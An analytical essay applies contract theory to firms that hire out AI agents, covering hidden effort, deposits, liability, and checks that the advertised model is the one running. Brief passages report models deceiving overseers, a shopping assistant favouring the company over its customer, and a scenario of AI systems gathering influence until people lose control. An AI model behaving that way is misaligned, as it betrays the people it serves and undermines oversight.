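# Principal-Agent Frictions When an AI Agent's Policy Can Be Inspected or Committed in Code

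## Hidden action, hidden information and limited commitment

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hires another, the agent, to act on its behalf and the two want different things. In agency theory, also called contract theory, economists work out what the principal should pay for and how much she loses because she cannot see or enforce everything she cares about. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the Nobel prize that Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmstrom shared that year, traces the problem back to Adam Smith. Smith thought that sharecropping gave tenants too little reason to improve the land and that company directors would look after other people's money less carefully than their own.

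The hired party may now do the work with an AI agent, which is a language model plus the code, tools and memory that let it carry out a task with little supervision. Nobody can inspect an employee's intentions, but an AI agent's owner can in principle show its software to a client, let the client check it, and lock it against later changes. If all of this worked, some of the usual contractual safeguards (bonuses, audits, deposits, penalty clauses) would be unnecessary. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, raise this possibility for work inside a firm. They write that most people dislike work, whereas developers can ostensibly design an AI agent's reward function so that it does not shirk and needs no monitoring. They also warn that nobody can be sure what a trained model is optimising. Between firms, a further difficulty is that the firm that sets up the AI agent is not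 the firm that wants the work done.

The principal is the person or firm that delegates a task and pays for it. The contractor, the "agent" of economics textbooks, is the person or firm that owns and runs the AI agent and receives the payment. "AI agent" means only the software, and its policy is the rule it uses to turn inputs into actions.

### The three frictions

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing AI agent hires a research firm's AI agent to check whether any of 400 suppliers is under sanctions. The manufacturer is the principal and the research firm is the contractor.

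Hidden action, which economists also call moral hazard, means that the principal cannot see what the contractor does after the two have signed. The research firm might run a large model that reads every company filing, or a cheap one that skims search results. Either way, the manufacturer receives a list of 400 names. If a bad supplier slips through, that is only weak evidence that the firm used the cheap model, since the large model misses some too.

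"Effort" in such a case is mostly spending on computing. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) reduces it to the choice of which model to run and how many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) to spend on the task. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) combines a longer list into one number, including tool calls, retries, how much of its memory the AI agent consults and whether it asks the user. The theory requires only a costly action that the principal cannot observe and that raises the chance of success.

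Hidden information means that the contractor knows something about its costs, abilities or circumstances that the principal does not. When this gap exists before the contract, economists call it adverse selection. The research firm may have checked 350 of the same suppliers for another client last month, so the job costs it almost nothing, but it has an incentive to quote the price of starting from scratch. Or it may know that its AI agent handles Turkish filings badly. Hidden information can also harm a whole market. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the standard used-car example, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only for average quality, so the sellers of good cars leave.

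Rauba and colleagues also list what a supervising AI agent cannot see in an agent to which it delegates: the text in its context window, the computation in its weights, and its reasoning traces, which may be revealed selectively or not at all. The weights differ from the other two because someone with access can read every number and still not know what the numbers do. Rauba and colleagues worry mainly about models with goals of their own, and they cite experiments in which models deceived their overseers. But a perfectly obedient AI agent will also shirk if its owner has configured it to.

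Limited commitment means that a party cannot bind itself now to do something it will later prefer not to do. The problem can arise on either side, even when nobody has hidden anything. The manufacturer may promise a bonus if no error turns up within ninety days and then, once it has the list, find fault with it to avoid paying. The research firm may wait until the manufacturer has built its ordering system around the firm's data format and then raise the price. Economists call the second case hold-up, in which one party exploits the other's sunk investment by reopening the terms.

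*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats the lack of commitment between self-interested AI agents as a safety problem too, because it can reward deception, and studies contracts that the agents negotiate themselves as a remedy. Courts often enforce commitments between people, but they need someone to summon. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents lack the identity and registration systems that let firms sue and be sued. This matters less if the AI agent acts for a registered firm that has signed the contract itself.

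Software blurs the line between hidden action and hidden information a little. An employee decides each day how hard to work, but a contractor who owns an AI agent may fix the model, token budget and instructions weeks before any client appears. A choice of low effort has then already been made when the contract is signed, so it counts as hidden information, and inspecting the program would reveal it. If the contractor can swap the program after signing, the problem is hidden action again.

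### The hidden-action model

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) formulates the problem as choosing a payment rule under two constraints: the agent must be willing to sign, and he will then do whatever suits him best. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published a version with finitely many outcomes in 1983, which is easier to compute with. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) presents a similar version.

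The contractor chooses one action from a list. Action i costs it cᵢ and leads to outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ. Outcome j is worth rⱼ to the principal. She sees the outcome and not the action, so the contract can only be a list of payments tⱼ, one for each outcome. If neither side minds risk, their expected gains from action i are:

- contractor: Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ
- principal: Σⱼ qᵢⱼ(rⱼ − tⱼ)

The payments cancel when the two are added, which leaves a total surplus of Σⱼ qᵢⱼrⱼ − cᵢ. To get action i, the principal has to satisfy:

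- the participation constraint, Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ ≥ 0, where 0 stands for what the contractor could earn elsewhere;
- the incentive constraint, Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼtⱼ − cₖ for every other action k;
- and, if the contractor has limited liability (a floor on its losses), tⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome.

In Grossman and Hart's two-step procedure, the principal first finds the cheapest payments that satisfy the constraints for each action. She then picks the action that leaves her the most after those payments.

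An example with two levels of effort and two outcomes shows where the loss comes from. Success is worth 20 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. High effort costs the contractor 3 and succeeds with probability 0.8. Low effort costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.5. The expected surplus is therefore 0.8 × 20 − 3 = 13 with high effort and 0.5 × 20 = 10 with low effort. High effort is the first best, meaning the outcome that maximises total surplus when the parties can observe and enforce everything. If the principal could write effort into the contract, she would pay 3 for high effort and nothing for low effort, and keep the whole surplus of 13. Holmstrom calls this a forcing contract.

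If the principal cannot observe effort, it can pay only by result, s after a success and f after a failure. The contractor then works hard if success pays at least 10 more than failure, because 0.8s + 0.2f − 3 ≥ 0.5s + 0.5f simplifies to s − f ≥ 10.

This is no obstacle if the contractor can lose money, because it can receive 5 after a success and pay 5 after a failure. Its expected pay is then 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, which equals its cost, and the principal still keeps 13.

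If no payment can go below zero, the cheapest way to create the gap is to set f = 0 and s = 10. Expected pay is then 8 against a cost of 3, so the contractor earns a rent of 5, which is the amount it earns above the least it would accept. The principal keeps 16 − 8 = 8. She would keep 10 by paying nothing and accepting low effort, so she does that instead, and total surplus falls from 13 to 10.

| Illustration | Pay after success / failure | Contractor's gain | Principal's gain | Total |
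|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract can name the effort | 3 for high effort, whatever the result | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Effort hidden, contractor can lose money | 5 / −5 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Effort hidden, no pay below zero, high effort | 10 / 0 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Effort hidden, no pay below zero, low effort | 0 / 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The harm from hidden action depends on V, the value of success. High effort is worth its cost when 0.3V exceeds 3, or V is above 10. With the zero floor on payments, the principal buys high effort only when 0.8V − 8 exceeds 0.5V, which requires V above about 26.7. Between these two values, the principal doesn't buy high effort even though it is worth its cost, so surplus is lost. Above 26.7, the contractor works hard, and hidden action only moves 5 from the principal to the contractor as rent. The three-action example in Dütting and colleagues is also this milder case. The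 best action creates a surplus of 4, and the principal buys it, keeping 3.5 while the agent gets 0.5. Economists count only lost surplus as waste, but a principal choosing safeguards will also care about the rent.

So hidden action does no damage by itself. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the general remedy as a franchise contract, under which the agent pays a fixed fee and keeps the entire benefit, and so weighs costs against benefits as the principal would wish. In the illustration, the contractor would pay 13 up front and keep the 20 if the job succeeds. This works only if the contractor can afford the fee and does not mind the risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) concluded that monitoring the action brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk.

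The remedy fails if the contractor cannot cover its losses, as with the zero floor above, or if it dislikes risk and wants extra pay for bearing it. Holmstrom illustrates the problem of risk with a repairman whose effort determines a machine's expected running time. Paying him by running time exposes him to luck, and the best available contract induces only half the first-best effort.

Where hidden action does cause a loss, even a noisy signal of the action is useful. Holmstrom proved that with a risk-averse agent, any signal that adds information about the action beyond what the outcome reveals can make both sides better off, provided that collecting and using it costs nothing. A token log that the contractor could not falsify would be such a signal.

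Pay by result can also fail completely. Dütting and colleagues include a 1991 result by Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz that no payment rule can bring about an action if some mix of other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower average cost. Suppose the manufacturer wants its list of suppliers kept off outside servers, and keeping it off costs the research firm something. If a leak wouldn't affect anything the manufacturer later sees, no bonus will get the firm to protect the list, and the manufacturer needs either an inspection or a restriction that the AI agent cannot get around. I expect code to become worthwhile soonest in cases like this.

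All this assumes that someone can work out the right bonus. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents negotiated mutually beneficial contracts when chance played little part in the outcome, but struggled when it played a large part. Outcomes are poor evidence of effort because chance affects them, so firms that let their AI agents negotiate the terms may not get the textbook contract.

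### Observable and verifiable

In the table's top row, the principal keeps 13 because the contract can specify the effort. This requires the effort to be verifiable as well as observable. Information is observable if the principal can see it, and verifiable if a court or a program can also act on it. The Academy's paper distinguishes three obstacles: the principal may not see the action, she may see it but have been unable to describe in advance what she wanted, or she may have seen it and described what she wanted, but a court still cannot establish what happened. The hidden-action model covers all three because in each the contract cannot make payment depend on the action.

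Suppose the research firm gives the manufacturer a live view of its logs, and the manufacturer sees that the firm is using the cheap model. If the logs are stored on the firm's own servers, where the firm could have edited them, and the firm disputes what they mean, a judge may still have little reliable evidence, and as far as the contract is concerned the principal is back at 10.

The principal can still make some use of knowledge that she cannot prove, since she can take her business elsewhere. Holmstrom notes in a footnote that labour contracts inside firms rarely mention monitoring information, and that employers use it anyway and keep to the implicit bargain because they care about their reputation. A contractor that expects to deal with a client only once, under a name it can change, has less reputation to protect.

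Courts and programs can also act on different facts. Software that holds the payment can check a digital signature instantly, but it has no good way to judge whether a sanctions check was "reasonably thorough". A judge can hear arguments about that, but the process is slow and expensive. A contract that relies on verifiable effort should therefore specify who will verify it.

### What code might change

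People who call an AI agent "transparent" may mean any of four things, and a contractor can supply one without the others.

The contractor can show the manufacturer the program: the weights, the surrounding code, the instructions and the tools. This most directly addresses hidden information, since the manufacturer might discover that the AI agent has no way to read Turkish. The contractor may not be able to show all of this, however, because many AI agents depend on a model that another company keeps on its own servers.

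Disclosing a program does not prove that it is the one running. A research firm could give the client the careful version and run a cheaper one. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running on it, might provide the evidence. The client does not need to see the program, because attestation can also show that it is identical to one an auditor has already examined.

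A principal who holds the true program, and has proof that it is running, still has to predict what it will do, such as whether it will succeed with probability 0.8 or 0.5. Model weights are much less useful for this than ordinary code. Hadfield and Koh mention a language model that developers had fine-tuned to write insecure code. It later suggested hiring an assassin to a user with marital troubles, though nothing in the training goal indicated that it would.

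Finally, code can make commitments binding. It can stop the contractor from changing the program or the AI agent from taking certain actions, and it can hold the principal's money so that she cannot withhold a promised bonus. If each side can read the other's program, each can write its program to act differently depending on the other's code.

An AI agent can sometimes be bound without being inspected. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a system in which an AI agent must supply a machine-checkable proof before a requested operation runs. The proof must show that the operation preserves the agreed constraints in every case that the contract's model of the situation allows. They prove that the constraints then hold throughout execution, even if the AI agent is hostile, and neither party has to inspect or trust the other's software. They also set out the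 further conditions needed for safety in the world itself. The approach looks better suited to enforcing prohibitions than diligence, because "send this list nowhere else" is easier to express as a condition on operations than "read the filings with care".

In the base example, a principal who wants to pay directly for high effort therefore needs the program, evidence that it is running and a usable prediction of its behaviour, all in a form that a court or a payment program will accept. If any of these is missing, she has to pay by result again.

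### The order of checks

A principal who is deciding which safeguards to drop should begin with the money, because the answer can make the technical questions moot.

1. Find out who pays for the computing and who bears the risk and the losses. If the contractor does not mind risk and can pay 5 after a failure, a contract based on results already gives the principal her 13, and inspecting effort adds nothing.
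2. Establish that the program on show is the program that runs. Until then, time spent reading it is wasted.
3. Ask whether anyone can predict, from that program or from tests of it, how the AI agent will behave on this particular task.
4. Check that a court or a payment program can act on the finding. If so, the principal can pay for effort itself. In the illustration with the zero floor, a perfect and verifiable inspection is worth up to 3 per job to her, the difference between 13 and 10, and she should not spend more than that on it.
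5. Look for what the contractor still knows privately. A program can disclose exactly what an AI agent does without disclosing what its owner pays for computing, so the haggling over price may go on as before.
6. Decide which terms to lock, and for how long. This includes the principal's own promise to pay, which a careful contractor will want locked before it spends anything on the job.

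## Who bears the cost, the risk and the loss

The hidden-action model assumes that effort costs the hired party something, that the hired party may dislike risk, and that its losses are limited. When a person does the work, all three assumptions describe that person. With an AI agent, the software does the work, but the contractor that owns it pays for the computing, receives the fee and is liable for damage. The need for safeguards therefore depends mostly on the contractor's finances and much less on the software's properties.

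### Effort as a computing bill

Hadfield and Koh suggest that developers could design reward functions to prevent shirking. This is plausible for the software itself, since a language model doesn't get tired or want time off. A firm that uses AI agents for its own production also pays for the computing and gets the benefit, so it has good reason to buy the right amount.

When the research firm runs the AI agent for the manufacturer, the cost of 3 in the base example becomes a bill from a model provider. The firm pays it, and the manufacturer gets most of the benefit. A better reward function may remove the AI agent's incentive to shirk, but the firm still saves 3 by choosing the cheap configuration.

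*Incentive-Responsive Agents* reports an experiment that separates the effect of telling a model its pay depends on success from the effect of putting more resources into the work. The 60 tasks involved scheduling meetings, combining tables, answering questions from documents and planning steps that depend on one another, and a program could check the answers. In half of the runs, the prompt told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. Separately, half of the runs got more resources. In those runs, the more valuable tasks went to a larger model with a thinking budget of 3,000 tokens instead of 1,200, and every task got an outside check and one retry. Each of the four combinations covered all 60 tasks, for a total of 240 runs.

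The message about the bonus had no measurable effect. With the basic resources, the success rate was 0.87 with the message and 0.90 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). Extra resources raised success from 0.90 to 1.00 overall when the prompt was neutral, and from 0.60 to 1.00 on the scheduling tasks. They also made each task 4.8 times as expensive, assuming the larger model's tokens cost four times as much.

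This is weak evidence about pay, because nobody paid the models. The models also always succeeded on three of the four kinds of task, so a message could have helped only on the 15 scheduling tasks. The results are more informative about cost, which rose from 0.82 to 3.96 units for the average task, while the success rate rose by 0.10. A contractor that had to use one setup for every task would choose the expensive one only if a success was worth at least about 31 units more than a failure (3.14 divided by 0.10). It would do better to spend the extra money on scheduling alone. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the contractor's AI agent cares about bonuses.

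The principal could pay the computing bill herself. In the base example, high effort would then cost the contractor nothing, so a tiny success bonus would be enough to induce it, and the principal would keep almost the full 13. But the contractor would have no reason to economise. Suppose a third configuration costs 7 and succeeds with probability 0.85. Its surplus is 0.85 × 20 − 7 = 10, no better than low effort, yet a contractor who receives a small success bonus and pays nothing for computing would choose it. The principal would have to cap the budget and also trust the bill, but a bill she can trust already gives her a way to verify effort.

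The contractor may not fully control the spending either. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an AI agent may serve without its user knowing. For instance, a developer that charges by the token may gain if its model uses more tokens than the job needs.

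### The cost of disliking risk

Economists often study risk with a model in which output is effort plus luck. Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom set out the conditions under which a simple linear contract is the best one in this setting. The contractor chooses effort e at a cost of e²/2, output is e plus a random term with variance v, and the contractor receives a fixed fee plus a share s of the output. It values a risky income at its average minus r/2 times its variance, so r measures how much it dislikes risk. Its gain is then:

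fee + se − e²/2 − (r/2)s²v

The contractor gets the most from this by setting e = s. The fee and the shared output only pass between the two sides, so they cancel when the principal's gain is added, and the total surplus is s − s²/2 − (r/2)s²v. This is largest when 1 − s − rsv = 0, which gives the optimal share:

s = 1 / (1 + rv)

If r = 0, the share is 1. The contractor keeps everything its effort adds and pays the principal a fixed sum, as in the franchise contract. If r = 1 and v = 1, the share is 0.5, effort is 0.5 and the surplus falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Half of this loss comes from the contractor's lower effort and half from the risk it still bears.

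A risk-neutral principal who could verify effort would pay a flat fee for e = 1 and bear all the risk. The surplus would be 0.5 whatever the contractor's attitude to risk. The last column shows how much she could gain from verification.

| Illustration, variance 1 | Contractor's share | Total surplus | Most that verified effort can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| r = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
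| r = 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| r = 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The r in this formula is the contractor's, because the contractor receives the risky income. Its value depends on who owns the contractor. If ten equal owners each have r = 1, each bears a tenth of the risk, and together they behave like one owner with r = 0.1. A listed company with thousands of shareholders should therefore care very little about the risk in a single small job, while a founder who has put her savings into a two-person firm may care a great deal.

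Copying has the opposite effect. Ten human researchers will make partly different mistakes, but ten copies of an AI agent that misreads Turkish filings will misread them for ten clients in the same week. If luck affects ten equal contracts identically, each contract carries ten times its normal risk burden. In the illustration, this lowers the optimal share for a contractor with r = 0.1 from 0.91 to 0.5. A principal who relies on pay by result should find out how many other clients depend on the same model.

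### Language models and risk

The software's attitude to risk does not enter the formula, because the software does not receive the income. That attitude can still affect the work, such as when an AI agent has to choose between a fast source that is occasionally badly wrong and a slow one that is reliable. A tendency to take risks would change the probabilities the contract is based on. Such tendencies would matter even more if AI agents negotiated terms for their owners.

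Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models choose consistently. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and had 23 models pick the one they preferred from each of many pairs, with no ties allowed. They showed each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of order on the choice. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

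They also offered the models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. For a chooser who maximises expected utility, the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The larger the model, the closer the value it gave a lottery came to this average. The same was true when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with the result of a future election.

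This is evidence only of consistency, and a consistent chooser can be bold, neutral or very cautious about risk. In a separate test, Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve often fit well how models valued different quantities of the same good. If a model with such a curve also maximises expected utility, it is cautious about quantities. It would value an even chance of 1 or 100 units the same as a certain 10, although the average is 50.5.

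*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) points towards risk neutrality instead. Its models chose between pairs of bets, and in many cases they seemed to value twice as much of a good twice as highly. The paper also separates two reasons for turning down a gamble for a large sum, wanting certainty and having no use for that much money, which economic models usually combine into one number. The two results need not conflict, since the goods and methods differed, but they don't establish a value of r for language models in general.

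There is some evidence that the differences between models persist across tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared models on dissimilar tasks, including steering a drone under uncertainty and allocating care to patients. Most models roughly kept their rank in risk-taking from one task to another. That would help a principal choose between models, but not predict how large a gamble a given model will take with her suppliers.

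Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, give reasons to doubt that answers to such questions reveal stable preferences. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions about values. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often changed the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. In another test, the models judged pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone. On uncertainty avoidance, the dimension closest to risk, the ratings changed significantly when the prompt cast the model as a job applicant or career coach instead of a hiring manager.

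Khan and colleagues also revisited a finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o valued lives differently by country. They too found a ranking when they used a four-point scale that forced a preference. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison of the 11 countries.

The forced choice may have created the ranking, or the model may have learned to give a polite answer when it can. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference if asked outright. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, but it does show that the format of the question can determine the result. I expect the same problem with bets, which Khan and colleagues did not test.

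Hadfield and Koh cite both papers and conclude that there is too little evidence to treat even current AI agents as textbook economic agents. They add that what holds for one generation may not hold for the next. For now, a principal who cares how an AI agent handles risk should test it on the gambles her own job involves, in the form they will take there.

### Loyalty to whoever writes the prompt

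Evidence on incentives is scarcer than evidence on preferences. In *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, as shopping assistants that had to serve a customer and also represent a company. In one scenario, the customer had $50,000 and wanted an electric car if possible. The company was Shell, and the prompt described the assistant as deeply committed to Shell's profits. The choice was between a Tesla at $40,000 and a Porsche Cayenne at $50,000.

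The prompts differed in who would read the assistant's explanation, with 30 trials for each combination of settings and 960 prompts across both scenarios. GPT-3.5 always bought the Tesla when only the customer would see the explanation, but when Shell would see it, GPT-3.5 bought the Porsche in 62% to 77% of the usable answers, depending on the settings. GPT-4 bought the Porsche in all but about 7 of 240 trials, regardless of who would see the explanation.

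Phelps and Ranson suggest that language models might respond to incentives much as salespeople respond to bonuses. Their experiment varied who saw the explanation but not pay, so it can't directly support that. The more worrying result for a principal is that GPT-4, the newer model, followed the company's instructions more faithfully and served the customer worse. Making a model more obedient therefore does not protect the client when the contractor writes its instructions.

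The other scenario added the developer's influence. The prompt told the assistant to follow OpenAI's ethical guidelines, and the customer asked for a Nazi propaganda film but said a romantic comedy would also do. Both models picked the comedy every time. Few people would object to that choice, but it shows that an AI agent may follow a standard its customer did not set.

### Who can be made to pay

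A penalty only works on someone who has something to lose. An AI agent may control an account, but the money in it belongs to a person or a company. Banning the software achieves little, since its owner can start an identical copy under another name within minutes. Unless the contractor who owns the agent has to bear the loss, the principal will bear it.

The law is mostly consistent with this. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a British Columbia tribunal that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own wrong answer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages. The decision concerned a small claim and does not bind other courts, but legislators have moved in a similar direction.

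In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, allow software to form a contract on behalf of the person or firm using it. In California, since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability for harm by arguing that the system caused it autonomously. The defendant can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable and how much of the fault was its own.

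The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers individuals' injuries, damaged property and lost private data, so it would not help a company that lost sales because of a faulty supplier list. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

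None of these rules makes the software a defendant. They also leave much to the contract when one business hires another, and commercial software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid. In the hidden-action model, such a cap means that the contractor's net payment cannot fall below zero, even if the contractor is rich, because the worst it can face is a full refund. This is the limited-liability case, in which the principal keeps 10 instead of 13.

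Even without a clause limiting its liability, a contractor can avoid paying damages by running the AI agent through a company that owns almost nothing. The principal should therefore check both the liability clause and the balance sheet of the company that signs.

### A deposit in place of an inspection

If the contractor has some money, a deposit can do much of what an inspection would do. Suppose the contractor in the base example puts up a deposit B, which the principal keeps if the job fails and returns if it succeeds. The contractor must still end up 10 better off after a success than after a failure to choose high effort. The deposit provides B of that difference, so the principal only has to pay 10 − B after a success.

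The contractor's expected pay is 0.8 × (10 − B) − 0.2 × B = 8 − B. Its cost is 3, so it earns a rent of 5 − B. The principal keeps 16 − (8 − B) = 8 + B.

With a deposit of B, she keeps 8 + B under high effort and 10 under low effort, so high effort is better for her when B is above 2. At a deposit of 5, the rent disappears and she keeps the whole surplus of 13.

| Illustration: deposit B | Pay after success | Contractor's rent under high effort | Principal's gain from high effort | Most that a perfect inspection can add |
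|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 0 |

The bottom row is the same contract as the one in the base example that pays the contractor 5 after a success and −5 after a failure. This is why a risk-neutral contractor who can cover the loss needs no inspection. On these terms, the contractor is equally well off with high or low effort, but raising the success payment by a cent makes high effort strictly better.

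To set these terms, she has to know roughly what high effort costs and how much it helps. She needs to know less under the franchise contract, because the contractor's stake in the result is the full 20, so it will choose the right effort even if computing costs more or less than she expected. But the contractor has to be able to lose its fee of 13 instead of a deposit of 5.

Tying up the money usually costs little. At an interest rate of 10% a year, holding 5 for ninety days costs about 0.12, while an inspection in the example could be worth up to 3. Where the forfeited money goes matters more. If a failed deposit disappears instead of going to the principal, as happens on some blockchain systems, she keeps only 8 + 0.8B. The deposit then has to exceed 2.5 before she prefers high effort, and even with a deposit of 5 she keeps 12 instead of 13.

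Deposits work poorly for rare disasters. In the two-effort model, the deposit that removes the rent equals the success probability under low effort times the cost of high effort, divided by the increase in success probability from high effort. In the base example this is 0.5 × 3 / 0.3 = 5. If a careless AI agent succeeds 99% of the time and a careful one 99.9%, and care still costs 3, the deposit rises to 0.99 × 3 / 0.009 = 330, or 110 times the cost of care. Few contractors would put up that much for an ordinary job, and a principal who cannot get the deposit has a much stronger reason to inspect.

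Insurance does not solve this problem. If an insurer covers the contractor's losses in full, the contractor has no more reason to be careful than before, and the insurer will want to know how the AI agent works. The insurer may then do the inspection and charge for it in the premium.

A deposit also gives the principal a reason to cheat. If she declares a good job a failure, she keeps the deposit and avoids the payment, a gain of 10 in the example whatever the size of the deposit. The contractor will want a third party or an automatic escrow to hold the money, and a definition of failure that someone other than the principal can apply. When a failure leaves no trace, as with the leaked supplier list, nobody can tell when to keep the deposit, so it does not encourage care.

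### Whether capable agents extract more

So far the contractor has been the agent in the economic sense. Participants in a debate about AI risk put the AI system itself in that role and ask how much it could extract from people as it becomes more capable. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and some come to seek influence, until people lose control of their future.

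The economist Robin Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous agency rents, and he thought the large economic literature on agency problems was strong evidence against it. Models in that literature typically produce modest rents, and he saw no reason in them to expect people to be worse off overall because their agents had become more capable. People hire lawyers and doctors who know far more than they do, and usually benefit.

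Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario depended on unusually high rents. He did not think so. On his account, AI systems could earn ordinary rents for a while and use them to gain influence, and the serious harm would come later, outside the tasks people had delegated to them. Agency models can estimate how much an agent earns from a job, but they do not cover what it does with those earnings afterwards. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the agency literature does not refute Christiano's scenario and has little bearing on it.

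They thought it more promising to study what would determine the size of the rents. Rents should rise when tasks are harder or monitoring is weaker, and fall with competition. AI systems are much easier to copy than skilled workers are to train, so it is unclear why competing agents would earn any rent when each could offer to work for less.

In the base example, a contractor with no money earns a rent of 5 even if a hundred rivals want the job. If a rival offers to work for a success payment of 7 instead of 10, the principal should expect low effort, because 7 is too little to make high effort worthwhile. Rivals with money can offer deposits or up-front fees, and this competition removes the rent. Under present law, any remaining rent goes to the AI agent's owner. An AI system could build up influence in the way Christiano fears only if it had some way to control that money in practice.

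Carlier and Davidson also found limits that apply to any use of agency theory for advanced AI. In these models, a change in how effort affects outcomes can produce a very different optimal contract, so results from one setting may not carry over to another. The models rarely have a principal who is weaker than the agent. After a long search that included asking contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most of the models also assume that someone can enforce the contract, which is reasonable for a company with assets and an address but doubtful for a system that could evade the courts.

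The most important gap for contracts is actions that nobody foresaw. In nearly all agency models, the principal knows every action the agent could take but cannot see which one it takes. A model in which the principal is unaware of some actions could at least show how a contract should divide losses that neither side predicted. Carlier and Davidson doubted that such models would teach much, because the harm follows directly from what the modeller assumes the principal has overlooked. That seems too pessimistic, since ordinary employers overlook things too, and a simple model can be useful even if its conclusion follows quickly from its assumptions.

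The deposit has the same weakness. A deposit of 5 can be enough to make the research firm pay for the careful model. But suppose its AI agent does something neither side had thought of, such as emailing all 400 suppliers to ask whether they are under sanctions, and the manufacturer loses 500 in business as a result. If the firm has no other assets, the manufacturer can keep the 5 but must absorb the other 495.

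## Checking that the program shown is the program that runs

A principal who cannot get a large enough deposit has to inspect the AI agent, but the program she sees may not be the one that runs. Suppose the research firm's careful version uses a large model, instructions to read every company filing and a paid sanctions database. If the firm runs a cheaper version instead, the list of 400 names will look much the same.

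Researchers who study paid access to language models call this "model substitution". The provider (the company that runs the model, which may be the contractor or its supplier) can replace the model on every request or only on some. It can also keep the right model but run it at lower numerical precision (quantisation), which saves computation and usually changes the answers only a little.

Substitution seems to be common. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier test in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that did not match the developer's weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey of unofficial resellers in which about 46% failed an identity test. Some of those failures may have innocent causes. The research firm may also be a victim if it buys access from a reseller and unknowingly passes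 on output from a model it didn't order.

### Published hashes and spot checks

The contractor can start by publishing a hash of the weights, a short string computed from the file that holds them. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file that produces the same string. Publishing the hash commits the contractor to one model without revealing it. But the contractor could still run a different model, so the principal also needs evidence from the run itself.

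Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, get this evidence by recomputing small pieces of the work:

1. The provider runs the model on ordinary hardware and records the numbers that pass from one group of layers to the next.
2. It sends the client hashes of those numbers.
3. The client picks a group of layers to check.
4. A protected processor at the provider's site loads only that group, confirms that the records match the hashes, and recomputes the group's output from its recorded input.

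The client never sees the weights. She must choose which pieces of the computation to check after the hashes arrive, because a provider that knew her choice in advance could compute only those pieces honestly. If the provider has tampered with 100 of 1,000 pieces, checking 10 at random finds at least one altered piece about 65% of the time. If it has tampered with only one, the same check finds it 1% of the time. Using a different model changes nearly every piece, so spot checks are much better at detecting a substituted model than a small, local change.

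Rounding also makes checking harder, because two honest runs on different machines give slightly different numbers. Jin and colleagues found that, in the 16-bit format they tested, the differences during inference (the ordinary use of a trained model) were large enough to hide cheating. A 32-bit format made the differences thousands of times smaller, but it takes twice the memory.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures the rounding instead of removing it, and checks whole requests. With every reply, the provider returns a hash of a record of the model's choices. The record takes up about a kilobyte per token. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. After getting a reply, she identifies herself and demands a proof. The provider must then recompute the reply with the full-precision model, forcing the same choice at each step, and prove how far the original probabilities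 were from the recomputed ones.

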